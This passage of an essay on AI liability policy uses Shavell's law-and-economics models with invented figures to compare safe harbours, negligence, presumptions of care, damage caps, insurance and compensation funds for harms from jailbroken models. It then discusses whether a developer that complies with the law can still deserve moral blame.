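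Developers usually know more than regulators about what their models can do and which safeguards are cheap. Under the American state laws, they also write the plan that the attorney general judges them against. If complying with that plan barred claims for damages, Tern 2's rival, which promised very little in its plan, could release a barely tested model without owing damages to the people it harmed.

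If compliance shields a developer from liability, the victim bears the loss. This is especially hard to defend when the victim is a bystander who never agreed to use the product and could have done nothing to make it safer. Ball points out that lawsuits compensate victims inefficiently. Only about half of the money from American tort claims reaches them, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines. That is a reason to find a better way to pay victims, but his safe harbour doesn't include one.

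### What a shield costs

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between regulation and lawsuits: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows why it is often best to use both. Both papers appeared in journals in 1984.

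An example with invented figures illustrates his argument. A successful attack on a developer's model would cause $100 million in harm. If the developer takes only the care that the law requires, the risk of such an attack is 10%, so the expected harm is $10 million. A further safeguard would cost $3 million and cut the risk to 5%, saving society $5 million in expected harm.

A shielded developer has no financial reason to add the safeguard, because it would pay 3 and only others would benefit. A developer liable for all the harm would add it, because its expected costs, including the safeguard, would fall from 10 to 8.

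The regulator could require the safeguard, but models differ. Suppose a second developer's model has the same risks of attack but could cause harm of only 20.

| Possible harm | Total expected cost without the safeguard | Total expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

If the regulator can't tell the two developers apart, it has to set the same rule for both. Their costs total 12 whether it requires the safeguard from both or from neither. Under liability, the total falls to 10 because the developers know their own models better than the regulator does, so the first adds the safeguard and the second doesn't.

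Liability can't replace regulation, however, because developers don't always pay for the harm they cause. If victims sue successfully only half the time, the safeguard saves the first developer just 2.5 in expected damages, so the developer won't spend 3 on it. The same happens if the company has only 50 in assets, because it would go bankrupt before paying more. In this example, liability gives the developer enough reason to buy the safeguard only if victims collect more than 60% of their losses.

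Victims of a jailbreak may often collect less than that. A criminal who learned how to make a poison usually won't reveal which chatbot he used, and the damages from a large attack could exceed what the developer is worth. A legal minimum still binds the developer in such cases. Shavell concludes that a regulator should usually set the minimum somewhat lower than it would without lawsuits, and let liability push the riskier companies above it.

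Shavell gives a numerical example in which companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best rule requires each company to spend about $86 on care. If each company can pay up to $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best required minimum falls to $70, and most companies spend more because they fear lawsuits. If companies can pay only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, liability is too weak to improve on regulation alone.

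Shavell's argument depends on companies knowing their own risks. A developer probably knows its model better than an official does, but it may underestimate dangers that the British AISI has seen while testing several companies' models. Shavell extends his analysis to a regulator with better information about a risk that all companies share. If companies greatly underestimate that risk, liability adds little, because they don't expect the lawsuits that would make them careful.

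### What liability costs when courts err

Suppose the developer can buy another safeguard for 4 that would cut the risk only from 10% to 9%. This would reduce the expected harm by just 1, from 10 to 9, so the safeguard isn't worth its cost. But the developer expects that after an attack, a jury would wrongly decide half the time that the safeguard was necessary and would have stopped the attacker. Without the safeguard, it therefore faces expected damages of 5, half the expected harm. It buys the safeguard to avoid paying those damages, and society loses 3 because it spends 4 to prevent a harm of 1.

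A shield would prevent this waste, but it would also lose the net gain of 2 from the useful safeguard in the earlier example. If these were the only two situations, a shield would do more good than harm if more than 40% of developers were in the wasteful one. Nobody knows the real proportion, and much of the disagreement between Ball and Weil comes from their different guesses about it.

There is some reason to trust courts with the details. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that a court examines a company's conduct only if harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to check companies whether or not anything goes wrong. A court can therefore look more closely at each case. But judges also tend to demand more than regulators do when regulation and tort liability both apply, according to De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci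 (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*.

Mistaken verdicts can also keep useful products off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, study this problem, assuming that companies earn less than their products are worth to society and that the government can't subsidise them. They find that a full shield for compliant companies is best if a product does more good than harm even when its maker is negligent. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages but not eliminate them.

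For instance, suppose a model is worth 30 to society and its careless release causes an expected harm of 10. Society is still better off with the model than without it, so a full shield would be justified. If the model is worth only 8, it would be better to keep some damages in place to give careless developers a reason to stay out of the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that a full shield might suit some medicines with very large benefits, but not cars or aeroplanes.

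Their argument applies less well to developers that certify themselves. In their model, the protection applies because a regulator has found a particular company or product safe. Tern's developer decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, so a shield would protect the developer's own judgement rather than a regulator's.

Weil answers the fear of lost innovation by arguing that a model that creates more value than harm should be profitable even for a developer that pays for all the harm. This is true only if the developer earns most of the value. Suppose it would earn 4 from a model worth 30 to society. Under strict liability, it would pay 3 for the useful safeguard and expect to pay another 5 in damages, so it would not release the model. Under a negligence rule that courts apply correctly, it would pay only for the safeguard, so it could release the model at a profit of 1.

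Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence liability for foundation models partly because, he argues, it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer.

### Between immunity and full liability

Ball would accept a rebuttable presumption of care instead of immunity, though he expects that fewer companies would then seek certification. The presumption could reduce wasteful precautions without discouraging useful ones. Suppose victims win 90% of justified claims about the useful safeguard and 50% of mistaken claims about the useless one, and the presumption lowers these rates to 70% and 30%.

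| Safeguard | Its cost | Expected damages for leaving it out, with the presumption | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 3 | 70% of 5 = 3.5 | Adds it |
| Useless | 4 | 30% of 10 = 3 | Leaves it out |

Setting the right strength for the presumption would be hard in practice. Victims in this example must still win more than 60% of the justified claims and fewer than 40% of the mistaken ones. Under the amended SB 813, any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it, so the presumption might have changed very few verdicts.

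Another option is to remove the shield if the developer knew of a weakness or concealed it. Every developer knows of some weaknesses, so the rule would have to specify which ones count. A sensible version might count only reproducible jailbreaks that could lead to serious harm and that the developer had enough time to act on.

If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could reduce its legal risk by not looking for weaknesses, so the rule would also have to cover weaknesses that the required tests would have revealed. Concealment is easier to define. A developer that hid a failed test from its certifier got its certificate by deceit, and Ball's proposal would remove its protection.

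A legislature could also cap damages and require developers to carry insurance up to the cap, but the cap must not be too low. In the earlier example, with a cap of 70, the developer would still add the useful safeguard, because halving the risk would save it 3.5 in expected damages. With a cap of 50, the saving would fall to 2.5, and the developer would leave the safeguard out.

Compulsory insurance ensures there is money for victims up to the insured amount. Weil adds that a reckless developer would have to convince a more cautious insurer before releasing a model. He wants the required cover to rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. For harm too large to insure, he would impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that suggest a catastrophe was likely. However, insurers would need to estimate the risk, and current robustness tests give them little information for doing so.

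The nuclear industry shares the cost of very large accidents through an insurance system that the US government supports. The Hyperdimensional essay mentions this system as a possible long-term model for catastrophic AI risks. Ball's paper suggests that developers might have full immunity only for incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, they would get a presumption of care or no protection.

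This would expose developers to claims over the worst disasters, where society most needs them to be careful, but leave victims of smaller incidents with nothing. Ball also notes that somebody would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit began.

Compensation without fault would help those victims. Developers could pay into a fund, and an injured person would only have to show that a jailbroken model had contributed to her injury, not that anyone was careless. Juries wouldn't have to decide what a reasonable red team would have found. The claim of the patient with the dispenser would be easy to decide, but that of a man who says a chatbot's answers ruined his marriage would be much harder, so the legislature would have to list the injuries that qualify.

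A flat fee would give developers no reason to add safeguards, because careful and careless developers would pay the same. The fund could charge more to developers whose models caused more claims, but it would then have to trace injuries to particular models. Lawmakers could also combine a fund with lawsuits against grossly negligent developers.

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect that any single rule for all AI, including blanket immunity, will usually be unworkable. They favour different rules for different uses and kinds of harm. A presumption of care might suit a product that outside experts have tested against a detailed standard, such as the pill dispenser. A developer that wrote its own plan and judged its own results has a much weaker claim to one.

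### Can a developer obey the law and still deserve blame?

Legal liability mainly determines who pays, while moral blame is a judgement about how somebody acted, given what they knew and could have done. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages without having done anything wrong. A company that behaved badly can also owe nothing because a legal shield protects it.

Liability and blame also divide differently. If the court awards the patient €10,000, every euro the nephew pays is one the dispenser's maker doesn't have to pay. Blame isn't a fixed sum, so although the nephew was foolish to play with a machine that controls his aunt's medicine, the company is no less to blame for deciding to rely on a weak safeguard.

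Suppose Tern's developer did everything the law required but released the model knowing that its weapons filter would sometimes fail, and an attacker got past the filter. Whether the developer is to blame depends partly on what it could foresee and control.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a manufacturer responsible because it can predict and control what its machine does. When a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, the manufacturer may be unable to do either, so blaming the manufacturer seems unfair. But nobody else has enough control to be blamed instead.

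This argument only partly excuses Tern's developer. The developer could not have predicted which wording would get past its filter, but it knew that some wording probably would. A farmer who leaves his gate open can't predict which cow will wander onto the road or which car will hit it. He is still to blame for the accident, because he knew that cows wander and could easily have closed the gate.

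Other philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard has argued that responsibility takes several forms, not all of which require control over the outcome. For example, people can demand that a developer explain why it released a model, and judge the explanation. A developer may be able to explain a failure by saying that the model learned the behavior by itself, but it would still have to explain why it released the model.

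Knowing that a product will sometimes cause harm isn't enough to make a company blameworthy either. Every car maker knows that some people will die in its cars, yet few people think making cars is wrong. Selling them can be justified if the cars do enough good and the company takes reasonable precautions and is honest about the danger. People also tend to accept a risk more readily if those who bear it share in the benefits or have agreed to it.

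By this standard, the developer of a homework tutor can release it knowing that pupils will sometimes trick it into giving them the answers. Tern's developer needs a much better justification, because a single failure could kill many people who never used the model or agreed to the risk. It would have to show that the chance of such a failure was very small, that Tern's benefits were large, and that no safer approach, such as limiting detailed biology answers to known laboratories, would provide most of those benefits. Compliance supports this justification only to the extent that the law required the developer to address these points.

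Alder, the dispenser maker, followed the standard but could still be to blame for the overdose. If nobody at Alder had thought of the two-euro timer, the company might deserve only mild criticism. If an engineer had proposed it and managers had rejected it because the standard didn't require it, the managers would deserve blame for the overdose, even if a statute protected the company from the patient's claim. They would have less excuse still if the company had lobbied to keep timers out of the standard.

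The people in a company who knew about a weakness may not be the ones who decided to release the product. The engineer who proposed the timer did much of what anyone could ask of her. Her managers can't excuse themselves by saying the whole company made the decision, because they were the ones who could have changed it.

A developer that deserves no blame may still owe the victim something. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Others may rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander would. A blameless developer is in a similar position when an attacker uses its model to harm someone. It should at least find out what happened, fix the weakness and help the victim, whether or not a court could order it to.
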